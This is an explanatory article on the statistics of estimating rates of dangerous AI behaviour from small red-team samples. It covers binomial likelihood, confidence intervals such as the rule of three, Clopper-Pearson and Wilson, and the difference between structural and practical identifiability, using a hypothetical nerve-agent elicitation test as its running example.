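# Practical identifiability of AI risk rates estimated from few red-team trials

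## Risk rates, trials and the likelihood of what was observed

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, usually through its prompts, to find out whether it will produce dangerous behaviour. A red team that counts its attempts can report a rate of dangerous behaviour as well as examples of it, and developers use such rates when they decide whether to release a model. The usefulness of a rate depends on its practical identifiability. A quantity is practically identifiable when the available data narrow it to a useful range. Structural identifiability is a different property, which a quantity has if unlimited data would determine its value. When the behaviour is rare and the red team makes a few hundred attempts, the range is often wide, even if every assumption of the analysis is true.

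Suppose a team makes 100 attempts to get a model to explain how to produce a nerve agent, and three succeed. The success rate in those 100 attempts is exactly 3%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive statements like this one from inferential statements, which also cover attempts that somebody might make. The developer's decision about whether to release the model rests on an inference from that 3% to how dangerous the model is, and the inference is much less certain than the description.

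### What the rate is a rate of

A *trial* is one independent attempt to elicit the harmful behaviour, scored yes or no. A *success*, from the attacker's point of view, is a trial in which the behaviour appears. The *risk rate*, p, is the probability that a trial of a stated kind is a success.

The kind of trial has to be stated because the risk rate depends on more than the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defines the rate as conditional on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (who attacks, and to what end) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

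The effect can be large. Earlier evaluators had reported that Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, complied with 31% of 160 supposedly harmful prompts when each was sent once without a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's refusals). Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts to the same model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its choice of words more random, and got 83% when they counted a prompt if any of its 50 responses complied. Their judge, the program that classifies responses as harmful or not, differed from the earlier one, but they expected the two to mostly agree. They also examined the prompts and found some that were hardly harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

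The estimated rate can depend on what counts as a trial. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a reference refusal. If each prompt is a trial, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among them. A claim about deployment needs the per-response rate, because users receive responses, and outsiders cannot calculate that rate. Messages may also not be independent, so Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert as one trial when the expert adapts each message to the previous reply.

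In the nerve-agent example, suppose that the team drew each prompt at random from one large pool, opened a fresh conversation every time, kept the attack method and settings fixed, and used a judge that makes no mistakes. The risk rate is then an average over that pool. It is still *latent*, meaning that the team has to infer it from the count of successes. Chouldechova and colleagues call the observed fraction the "attack success rate" and the unknown probability it estimates the "attack success probability". The three successes prove that the model can produce the instructions, but they show much less about how often it does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes this point about red teaming in general, noting that finding an input that triggers a failure does not establish the failure's frequency.

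### The binomial likelihood

If n independent trials all have the same risk rate p, the probability of exactly k successes follows the binomial formula:

P(k successes) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The factor C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed. For three successes in 100 trials, it equals 161,700. Trying different values of the risk rate p shows how well each accounts for this result. Exactly three successes occur in 22.7% of such tests if p is 3%, in 6.1% if p is 1%, and in only 0.6% if p is 10%.

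The *likelihood* is this same probability with the data held fixed and p allowed to vary. Since C(n, k) does not involve p, it can go, which leaves

L(p) = p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The *maximum likelihood estimate* is the value of p that makes L(p) largest. The logarithm of L(p) is k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p), and its slope is k/p − (n − k)/(1 − p). Setting the slope to zero gives p = k/n. This justifies the obvious estimate of 3% from three successes in 100 trials, because no other risk rate makes that result more probable.

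That is weaker support for the estimate than it sounds. Cole, Chu and Greenland (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood, Profile Likelihood, and Penalized Likelihood*, stress that a maximum likelihood estimate is usually not the most probable value of the parameter, because likelihood theory doesn't assign probabilities to parameters. The 22.7% above is the probability of the observed count if the rate is 3%, not the probability that the rate is 3%. A rate of 2% would make the observed count 80% as probable as the best estimate does.

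### From a likelihood to an interval

This suggests building a range from every risk rate that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. The log-likelihood at 3% is 3 ln 0.03 + 97 ln 0.97, or −13.47, and it is lower at other rates.

| Candidate risk rate | Log-likelihood | Distance below the maximum | Within 1.92? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −16.38 | 2.91 | no |
| 1% | −14.79 | 1.32 | yes |
| 3% | −13.47 | 0 | yes |
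| 5% | −13.96 | 0.49 | yes |
| 7% | −15.02 | 1.54 | yes |
| 8% | −15.67 | 2.19 | no |

The cut-off of 1.92 comes from large-sample theory. Over many repetitions, twice the gap between the maximum log-likelihood and the log-likelihood at the true value approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The 95th percentile of that distribution is 3.84, and half of that is 1.92. Cole and colleagues describe the limits equivalently as the points where the likelihood has fallen to 14.7% of its peak. For three successes in 100 trials, solving numerically gives limits of 0.75% and 7.6%. This range is the *likelihood-ratio interval*, and its upper end is about ten times its lower end.

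The range from 0.75% to 7.6% is also a 95% *confidence interval*. The 95% describes the procedure. If many teams ran such tests and computed their intervals the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, provided that all the assumptions held. People often misread the 95% as the probability that the true rate lies in this particular interval, but as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, one particular interval either contains the true value or does not. To attach a probability to the rate itself, a developer also needs a prior distribution over possible rates.

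Even the 95% is approximate here. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, explain that exact coverage is generally unattainable with ordinary methods because successes come in whole numbers. With 100 trials and a true risk rate of 1%, the likelihood-ratio interval contains the true rate whenever there are three or fewer successes, which happens in 98.2% of runs. If the true rate is 2%, coverage drops to 85.2%, mostly because the interval for a run with no successes has an upper limit of 1.9% and so excludes 2%. So-called exact intervals avoid such shortfalls but are wider. Brown and colleagues examined the likelihood-ratio interval but did not include it among the three they recommend for a single proportion. Its advantage is that the same method also works for models with several unknown quantities.

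### Why rates belong on a logarithmic scale

Risk rates of one in a thousand and one in a million look the same when plotted on a linear axis from 0 to 100%. Over a million uses, however, the first rate means a thousand harmful outputs on average, and the second means one.

The expected number of harms equals the number of uses times the risk rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this formula to measured failure rates as a first approximation that assumes independent outputs and fixed conditions. The paper repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure, the strictest limited to harmful outputs and the loosest including non-refusals and gibberish. In the nerve-agent example, a million attempts of the tested kind would produce from about 7,500 to 76,000 successes.

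Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show why tiny rates deserve attention with an example of a one-in-a-million risk per query and a million queries a day. The expected number of harmful outputs is then one a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that deployment queries often outnumber evaluation queries by orders of magnitude, so a behaviour can go unobserved in testing and still occur regularly in use.

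The important measure of error is therefore the factor by which an estimate is wrong. Reporting 2% when the truth is 1% doubles the estimate of expected harms, and so does reporting two in a million when the truth is one in a million, though the first error is ten thousand times larger in percentage points. A logarithmic scale puts equal factors at equal distances, so Angell and colleagues score their estimates by the logarithm of the ratio between each estimate and a reference value. The rates they deal with vary too widely for a linear scale to work well. For one harmful query to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, they estimated a risk of just under one in a million, while the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings of that query had a risk of 19%.

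The likelihood-ratio interval contains the same rates on a logarithmic scale, because changing the scale does not change which rates have a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the maximum. The upper limit is further from the estimate in percentage points, 4.6 against 2.2 for the lower limit. But the lower limit is further away on the logarithmic scale, because it is a quarter of the estimate, while the upper limit is two and a half times the estimate.

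Zero cannot be shown on a logarithmic scale, so Angell and colleagues had to leave out queries whose reference estimate was zero. They also raised any estimate below one in a million to that value. A red team with no successes has the same problem, because its maximum likelihood estimate is 0/n, and a rate of zero would imply no harm at any volume of use.

### The same test, run again

The binomial formula can show how often that would happen to a team whose model is not harmless. If the true risk rate is 1%, a million uses would produce about 10,000 harmful outputs. If the team repeated its 100 trials many times at that rate, the formula gives the share of runs that would end with each count of harmful outputs.

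| Successes in 100 trials | Share of runs | Reported rate | Implied harms per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 37.0% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 2% | 20,000 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 4% or more | 40,000 or more |

The estimate equals the true rate in only 37.0% of the runs and is zero in 36.6%. Its standard deviation is one percentage point, as large as the true rate. The trials are independent, the rate is constant, the judge is perfect and the formula is correct, so the error comes from having too few successes, an average of one per run.

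This makes it hard to compare runs. If two teams test this model separately, there is a 19% chance that one finds nothing while the other reports 2% or more, and they may look for a difference in method that does not exist. A patch that does nothing can also appear to work. Suppose that the developer in the opening example patches the model after seeing three successes, repeats the test and gets none. If the rate was 1% all along and the patch did not change it, there was still a 37% chance of a clean second run.

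Rarer behaviour is even easier to miss. Kaur calculates that at a true rate of one in a thousand, a benchmark of 520 prompts produces no harmful output 59% of the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that an absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low. Their reasons are mostly practical. Red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources, and results can vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model. This variation adds to that in the table above, where more than a third of the runs find nothing even though the team, the prompts and the model never change.

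## Structural and practical identifiability

A developer who sees no successes in 100 trials cannot tell a risk rate of 1% from one in a million, but 10,000 trials would almost certainly distinguish them. The risk rate is practically unidentifiable in this case, because the only problem is too few trials. Some other quantities are structurally unidentifiable, meaning that no number of trials would be enough to determine them.

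Let θ stand for a model's unknown parameters and P_θ for the probability distribution of the data when the parameters equal θ. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, a guide for systems biologists, call a model identifiable if different parameter values always lead to different distributions:

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ only if θ₁ = θ₂

For random counts, this condition defines structural identifiability, because unlimited data would reveal the distribution and therefore θ. The risk rate meets the condition even in a test with one trial. The trial succeeds with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p, so two different rates never give the same distribution. The definition does not depend on how many trials a team can run, and Preston and colleagues treat structural identifiability as a minimum requirement.

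### A product that no number of trials can split

Suppose the nerve-agent team wants to know why its model has a risk rate of about 3%. Let a be the probability that the model answers instead of refusing, and c the probability that an answer is accurate enough to be dangerous. The risk rate is then p = a × c. If the team records only whether each trial produced dangerous instructions, three successes in 100 trials give the likelihood

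L(a, c) = (ac)^3 × (1 − ac)^97

The two unknowns enter the likelihood only as a product. Whatever results the team gets, a model that always answers and is accurate 3% of the time has the same likelihood as one that answers 3% of the time and is always accurate. If the team ran 10,000 trials and saw 300 successes, the 95% interval for the product would shrink to between 2.7% and 3.3%, but a could still be anything from 2.7% to 100%.

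This may not matter to a developer who only wants the risk rate of the present model. But if the next model refuses just as often and always gets the chemistry right, its risk rate will equal a, which could be 3% or 100%. Preston and colleagues warn that a parameter with no influence on the data in hand can become critical when somebody uses the mathematical model in new conditions.

The team can solve the problem by recording refusals. If 20 of the 100 trials drew an answer and three of those answers were accurate, the estimates are 20% for a and 15% for c. As *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) explains, extra data cannot remove a structural failure unless they change what the model has as its output, and here the output of a trial has gone from one yes-or-no result to two. (Judges with unknown error rates can cause a structural failure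 too.)

### A peak without a limit

Practical identifiability is harder to define. *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2009) proposed a definition for people who fit models of chemical reactions in cells. A parameter is practically non-identifiable if the likelihood has a unique optimum for it but the likelihood-based confidence region extends infinitely in at least one direction. For a single parameter at the 95% level, that region is the likelihood-ratio interval with a log-likelihood cut-off of 1.92. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler criterion, under which a model and a data set are practically identifiable together if the confidence intervals of all the estimated parameters are finite.

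Counts can fail this test when the number of attempts is unknown, a case that Maclaren, Nicholson and colleagues analyse in *Invariant Image Reparameterisation* (2025). Suppose an outside researcher knows that a service logged 3, 5, 4, 6 and 2 dangerous outputs on five days, but not how many attempts attackers made. Assume that attackers made the same number of attempts, N, each day and that every attempt had the same success rate, p. Unlimited days of data would determine both N and p, because the daily counts have mean Np and variance Np(1 − p), so the variance divided by the mean is 1 − p.

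With five days, the best fit is seven attempts a day and a success rate of 57%. A thousand attempts at 0.4% fit almost as well, and so do a million at four in a million. As N grows and p shrinks to keep their product at four, the log-likelihood levels off only 0.55 below its maximum. Because it never falls by 1.92, the researcher can give no upper limit for N and no lower limit above zero for p. N must be at least six, since one day had six successes. The model is structurally identifiable, but for large N the data depend almost entirely on the product Np, so the problem with a and c recurs approximately.

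### The profile likelihood

Raue and colleagues detect both kinds of failure with the *profile likelihood*. To profile one parameter, the analyst fixes it at a value, refits all the others, and records the best log-likelihood attainable:

PL(θᵢ) = max of log L(θ) over all parameters except θᵢ

In the daily counts, when N is fixed at 50, the best-fitting value of p is 8%. The analyst records the log-likelihood of that pair, then repeats this for other values of N. When a model has only one unknown, there is no other parameter to refit, so the profile is the ordinary log-likelihood.

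| Shape of the profile | 95% interval | Example | Effect of more data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat along its top | Contains the whole flat stretch | Probability a of an answer, if the team records only successes | The flat stretch remains |
| Has a peak, but never falls by 1.92 on one side | No limit on that side | Attempts per day, N, from five daily counts | A limit eventually appears |
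| Has a peak and falls by more than 1.92 on both sides | Finite | Risk rate after three successes in 100 trials | The interval narrows |

If the researcher collects four times as many days of data and the same pattern of counts repeats, every difference in log-likelihood becomes four times as large. The gap of 0.55 grows to 2.2, which exceeds 1.92, so N acquires an upper limit. Along a flat profile, the gap remains zero, so the additional data don't help.

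The argument holds on average for real data, which do not repeat so neatly. The average gap per trial between the true parameter value and a rival is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. *The geometry of sloppiness* (2016), a mathematical treatment of poorly determined models, uses it as a kind of distance between parameter values, which is zero only if they give the same distribution. If the true risk rate is 1% and the rival is 0.1%, the divergence is 0.0141, so the gap averages 1.4 after 100 trials and reaches 1.92 after about 137. The gap between two pairs of a and c with the same product is zero after any number of trials.

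Estimating the success rate from daily counts alone can take a long time. If the true rate were 0.1%, the variance of the counts would be 99.9% of their mean. The researcher would need about eight million days of counts to distinguish that ratio from 1 by two standard errors, so it would be quicker to ask the service how many attempts it received.

New kinds of measurement can also remove a parameter's structural non-identifiability but leave it practically non-identifiable. Raue and colleagues fitted a model of a signalling pathway in which four parameters had flat profiles because the data included no absolute concentrations. When they added two hypothetical measurements, one of them an absolute concentration, all four parameters became structurally identifiable, but one remained practically non-identifiable.

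### The dispute over Fisher information

A profile requires a new fit at every point, which is slow for a model with many parameters. *Fisher information*, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, is a faster alternative. One divided by its square root approximates the standard error. For a risk rate p estimated from n trials, it equals n/(p(1 − p)). A model with several parameters has a Fisher matrix, which is invertible if the curvature is positive in every direction.

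Wang and Hao (2025), in *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models*, note that practical identifiability has no universally accepted definition. They propose a definition and prove that it is equivalent to the Fisher matrix being invertible. Their method and profile likelihoods agreed about which parameters were identifiable in a polynomial and in the Hill function, an S-shaped curve common in biology. The polynomial is a weak test because it is linear in its parameters, so curvature describes the least-squares fit exactly.

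The criterion is very lenient for a risk rate. The Fisher information, n/(p(1 − p)), is positive for any number of trials and every rate strictly between 0 and 1, so one success in two trials would pass. Preston and colleagues use invertibility of the Fisher matrix to test local *structural* identifiability, meaning that no nearby parameter value gives the same distribution. For practical identifiability, they also ask whether the information is large enough to make the uncertainty acceptable.

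Raue and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that the curvature-based interval of a structurally identifiable parameter is always finite, so it cannot show that the likelihood-based interval is infinite. A function that Preston and colleagues discuss, f(θ) = 1 + 1/θ, illustrates this. Suppose a single measurement of f, with normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.3, gives 1.5. The best estimate of θ is then 2, and the curvature there gives a standard error of 1.2 and an upper 95% limit of about 4.4. But as θ goes to infinity, f approaches 1, which is only 1.7 standard deviations from the measurement. The log-likelihood therefore falls by less than 1.39 as θ rises above 2, which is too little to give the 95% likelihood-based interval an upper limit.

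The same thing happened in the signalling pathway, where the curvature at the optimum gave an upper limit of about 1.4 for the rate at which a protein complex enters the cell nucleus, but the profile gave no upper limit. *The geometry of sloppiness* contains a two-parameter example in which the Fisher matrix is well behaved at every interior point but the confidence region can still be infinite.

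Wieland and colleagues add that curvature-based intervals depend on the scale used for the parameter. For one success in 100 trials, the interval is −0.95% to 2.95% if the analyst works with p and 0.14% to 7.0% with log p. The likelihood-ratio interval is 0.057% to 4.3% on both scales. Heinrich, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2025) update that review in *On structural and practical identifiability* and warn that fast approximations to the profile likelihood typically make intervals too narrow.

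Wang and Hao (2026) accept part of the criticism in a second paper, *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*. They point out that the Fisher matrix leaves out the model's second derivatives, and report an HIV model in which this omission made the estimate of a parameter's uncertainty wrong by more than a factor of ten. They use the full curvature of the fitted loss instead. For a single risk rate this changes nothing, because at the estimate k/n the curvature of the log-likelihood equals the Fisher information, n/(p(1 − p)). It doesn't help with 1 + 1/θ either, because their correction is proportional to the misfit, and a single measurement can be fitted perfectly, which makes the correction zero. In both cases the important part of the likelihood is far from its peak, so the curvature at the peak doesn't describe it.

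The 2026 paper also compares three definitions of practical identifiability. The profile definition requires an interval with limits on both sides. The Bayesian definition requires a posterior that falls away on both sides of its peak, and a posterior interval no wider than a stated tolerance when the prior interval was wider. The third definition requires that small changes in the data move the estimate only slightly. Wang and Hao state that this third definition is local and does not exclude distant parameter values that fit equally well.

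Much of the dispute is therefore about which question the term should refer to. The profile definition suits risk rates better, because a developer needs to know whether the data rule out rates far from the estimate. A rate of 1% and a rate of one in a million require different decisions, however sharply the likelihood curves at the estimate. Defining the term by stability is also awkward for counts, because a count cannot change by less than one success, and going from one success to two doubles the estimate.

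### Zero successes and the choice of scale

After zero successes in 100 trials, the log-likelihood is 100 ln(1 − p), which rises as p shrinks. On a logarithmic scale it has no maximum, because a smaller rate always fits slightly better. Strictly, the definition of Raue and colleagues does not cover this case, because it requires a unique optimum. The finite-interval criterion still applies, and log p fails it because the interval has no lower limit. A rate of one in ten thousand would produce a clean run 99.0% of the time and a rate of one in a million 99.99% of the time, so a clean run barely helps distinguish them.

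On the ordinary scale from 0 to 1, the same interval runs from 0 to 1.9% and is finite, as is every other interval on that scale. A team that ran no trials could report an interval of 0 to 100%, and the risk rate would still count as practically identifiable. A Bayesian analysis can have the same problem because, as Wang and Hao note, a prior with bounded support makes every credible interval finite.

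Wieland and colleagues count scale independence as an advantage of profile intervals. An interval contains the same rates on any scale, but one that extends down to zero is finite on a linear scale and infinite on a logarithmic scale. *The geometry of sloppiness* addresses this in its definition, which requires the confidence region to be bounded under a stated measure of distance.

Fisher information is even less reliable when there are zero successes. Putting the estimate of zero into the usual formula for the standard error of p gives zero, which would mean that the team had measured the rate perfectly. On the logarithmic scale, the information is np/(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does, implying that the trials taught the team nothing about the rate.

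The choice of scale should depend on the decision. If a developer only needs to know that the rate is below 5%, the ordinary scale works and 100 clean trials are enough. Estimating the expected number of harmful outputs also requires a lower limit on the rate.

### One success and the need for a tolerance

One success in 100 trials supplies the missing limit. The log-likelihood is now ln p + 99 ln(1 − p), which falls without bound on both sides of 1%, so the interval for log p is finite at every confidence level. The rate is therefore practically identifiable under both the 2009 and the 2021 definitions. However, the likelihood-ratio interval covers a 76-fold range, and the so-called exact interval, which the next section computes, covers about a 215-fold range, from 0.025% to 5.4%, or from 250 to 54,000 harmful outputs per million uses. Because a finite interval can be this wide, finiteness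 is too weak a standard for a decision about release.

*The geometry of sloppiness* concedes that a bounded region can be too large to satisfy a practitioner. Heinrich and colleagues still keep the finite-interval definition because they consider it the only one that gives a clear criterion and takes account of the actual data. They also acknowledge the criticism that the choice of confidence level is arbitrary. This choice matters for the daily counts, where the number of attempts per day has an upper limit of a little under 500 at 70% confidence but no upper limit at 95%.

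Several authors use a measure of precision instead. Liu, Maini and Baker (2025), in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*, treat practical identifiability as a matter of degree, measured by the width of the 95% profile interval, and design experiments to narrow that interval. Heitzman-Breen, Dukic and Bortz (2025), in *A practical identifiability criterion leveraging weak-form parameter estimation*, base their criterion on the noise level and the estimator's mean-square error. In *A Data-Assimilation-Augmented Optimization Framework for Parameter Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (2026), a parameter is practically identifiable if its average relative error over many simulated data sets is no larger than the measurement error.

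That last rule shows why a tolerance doesn't transfer easily between fields. If the true risk rate is 1%, the average relative error of an estimate from 100 trials is 73%. The example has no measurement error to compare this with, because its judge is perfect and all the variation comes from chance. *Identifiability of car-following dynamic* (2021), a study of traffic models, concludes that no universal cut-off is possible.

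The tolerance for a risk rate can naturally be expressed as a factor. A rate is practically identifiable to within a factor T if the upper limit of its 95% interval is at most T times the lower limit. When successes are rare, the ratio of the two limits depends almost entirely on the number of successes, k, and is approximately exp(3.92/√k). Three successes in 100 trials roughly meet a tolerance of ten, but one success does not, and a tolerance of two requires about 32. A developer concerned only that the rate might be too high could instead set a ceiling for the upper limit, which a run with no successes could meet.

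### Wrong models, biased estimators and failed optimisers

Raue and colleagues assume an adequate statistical model before they look for practical non-identifiability. A wrong model can instead produce a precise but incorrect estimate. If a team draws its prompts from a pool unlike the one that matters, 10,000 trials will give a narrow interval around the wrong rate, and more trials will narrow it further.

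Bias is also a separate problem from identifiability. The estimate k/n is unbiased. If the true rate is 1% and the 100-trial test is repeated many times, the estimates average exactly 1%, including the estimates of zero. A team could avoid estimates of zero by reporting (k + 1)/(n + 2), an old formula that adds one success and one failure to the observed results. Its estimates would then average 1.96%, nearly twice the true rate. The choice of formula doesn't change the likelihood or the range of rates that fit the data.

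Numerical problems are easy to confuse with non-identifiability, because a program that searches for the best fit can stop at an arbitrary point on a flat ridge of the likelihood. Preston and colleagues recommend simulating data from known parameters and trying to recover them, but that test can fail because of either the data or the program. Comparing several searches from different starting points helps to separate the causes. If they end at different parameter values with the same likelihood, the parameters are poorly determined. If the likelihoods differ, at least one search stopped too early. A single risk rate needs no search because k/n gives the best fit exactly, so the program cannot be the cause of a wide interval for it.

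### Is this only a new name for a wide interval?

For a single risk rate with a few successes, "practically non-identifiable" means little more than that the rate's interval is wider than the stated tolerance. A team that reports both the interval and the tolerance has left out nothing important.

The term is more useful when a statistical model has several unknowns, because two intervals can both be too wide for most purposes but need different remedies. After three successes in 100 trials, the interval for the risk rate runs from 0.75% to 7.6%, and the interval for a, the probability that the AI model answers, runs from 0.75% to 100%. Another 9,900 trials will pin down the risk rate to within about a tenth of its value, but they won't show whether the AI model answers 3% of requests or all of them. To learn that, the team would do better to count the refusals in the first 100 trials.

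The objection also assumes that the team has seen the wide interval. In the example of 1 + 1/θ, software that relies on curvature would print an upper limit of 4.4 for a parameter that has no upper limit, and nothing in the output would prompt anyone to look further.

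## Estimating one rate from zero, one or two successes

The maximum likelihood estimate after trials with no successes is zero, but *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) reviews decades of warnings from medicine and engineering against treating the risk itself as zero. An upper limit on the rate is more useful, and is easy to calculate if the trials are independent and share the same risk rate.

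### The rule of three

If the risk rate is p, the probability of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability reaches 5%, because any higher rate would produce a clean run less often than that:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 trials, the bound is 2.95%. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided they have more than 30 patients. At 30 trials, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. For other confidence levels, *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives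 the general form −ln(α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of error. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The expression (1 − p)^n is also the chance that n trials will miss a real danger. Kaur calls it the false-certification probability and calculates it for test sets of various sizes, including the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests.

| True risk rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
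|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If the true rate is 1%, it takes 299 trials to keep the chance of seeing no successes below 5%, and 2,995 if the rate is 0.1%. The rule of three approximates the required number of trials as 3 divided by the rate, so a rate of one in a million would need about three million trials.

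The rule of three limits the underlying rate, but people also use it to predict future counts. After 100 trials with no successes, they predict no more than three successes in the next 100. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, find that this prediction warrants between 87.5% and 93.75% confidence, and they suggest a rule of four instead. The prediction is too strong because the next count varies by chance around its mean. If the rate were 3%, the next 100 trials would produce four or more successes 35% of the time.

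Testing for many kinds of harm also weakens the bound. A red team that runs 100 trials for each of 20 kinds and sees no successes can put a 95% upper bound of 3.0% on any one rate, but it can't be 95% confident that all 20 bounds hold. If every true rate were just above the bound, at least one kind would produce no successes in nearly 64% of such tests. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the 20 kinds raises each bound to 5.8%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* develops an alternative that covers only the outcomes that did not appear, which avoids correcting for every possible outcome.

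### Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals

The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, also called the exact interval, extends this reasoning to runs with successes. If k successes are observed, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. For one success in 100 trials, solving 1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.025 gives a lower limit of 0.025%. The upper limit, computed numerically, is 5.4%.

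A two-sided exact 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After no successes in n trials, its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 3.6% for 100 trials. A team that wants only an upper bound can put the full 5% there, which lowers the limit to 3.0%. The likelihood-ratio interval has an upper limit of 1.9% because it excludes only rates at which fewer than 14.7% of runs would have no successes. If a report gives only "the 95% upper limit", the phrase could refer to any of these values.

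The *Wilson interval* relies on a normal approximation. It contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed fraction, with the standard error calculated at p:

|k/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the limits. With no successes, the upper limit simplifies to 3.84/(n + 3.84). *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) notes that this resembles 3/n and that it still works with one or two trials, when 3/n exceeds 100%. The resemblance is only approximate. Tuyl and colleagues trace the rule of three (3/n) to the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit and show that no other popular frequentist method leads to it.

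| Successes in 100 trials | Clopper-Pearson 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit | Wilson 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.6% | no lower limit | 0 to 3.7% | no lower limit |
| 1 | 0.025% to 5.4% | 215 | 0.18% to 5.4% | 31 |
| 2 | 0.24% to 7.0% | 29 | 0.55% to 7.0% | 13 |
| 3 | 0.62% to 8.5% | 14 | 1.03% to 8.5% | 8 |

The upper limits agree to within a tenth of a percentage point, so a developer who needs only an upper limit can use either method. After one success, however, Wilson's lower limit is seven times Clopper-Pearson's and is too high to trust. If the true rate were slightly below 0.18%, the Wilson interval would exclude it whenever a success occurred, and its coverage would be only 84%. The coverage of a Clopper-Pearson interval never falls below 95%.

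The Clopper-Pearson interval is the better choice for a red team that has one success and wants to state the smallest plausible number of harmful outputs, although many statisticians consider it needlessly wide. For proportions in general, Brown and colleagues give good advice in recommending the Wilson interval for small samples, along with a Bayesian interval based on the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior.

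### Precision depends on the number of successes

The standard deviation of the estimate k/n is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing it by p gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The approximation holds when p is small. The relative precision of an estimate then depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of successes. The relative standard error is 100% for 100 trials of a behaviour with a rate of 1%, and also for 10,000 trials of a behaviour with a rate of one in ten thousand. Reducing it to 10% takes 100 expected successes, which means 10,000 trials at a rate of 1% and 100 million at a rate of one in a million.

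McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, turn this into a rule for planning. They divide the margin of error, which is half the width of the interval, by the rate itself, and they recommend a relative margin between 0.1 and 0.5. With the normal approximation, the required number of trials is

n = 1.96² × (1 − p)/(m² × p)

where m is the relative margin. Even the loosest recommended value, 0.5, takes about 1,500 trials at a rate of 1%, 15,000 at 0.1% and 15 million at one in a million. In each case the team would expect about 15 successes. The formula requires a guess at p before testing begins, and for a rare harm the guess may be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

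### How the textbook interval fails

Many evaluation reports use a simpler interval, which statisticians call the normal or Wald interval:

k/n ± 1.96 × √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n)

Unlike Wilson's interval, the Wald interval uses the standard error at the observed fraction. With no successes, that standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. With one, two or three successes in 100 trials, the lower limit is negative.

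This interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated language model evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also performed poorly. It cannot help when no trial succeeds, because every resample then also contains only failures.

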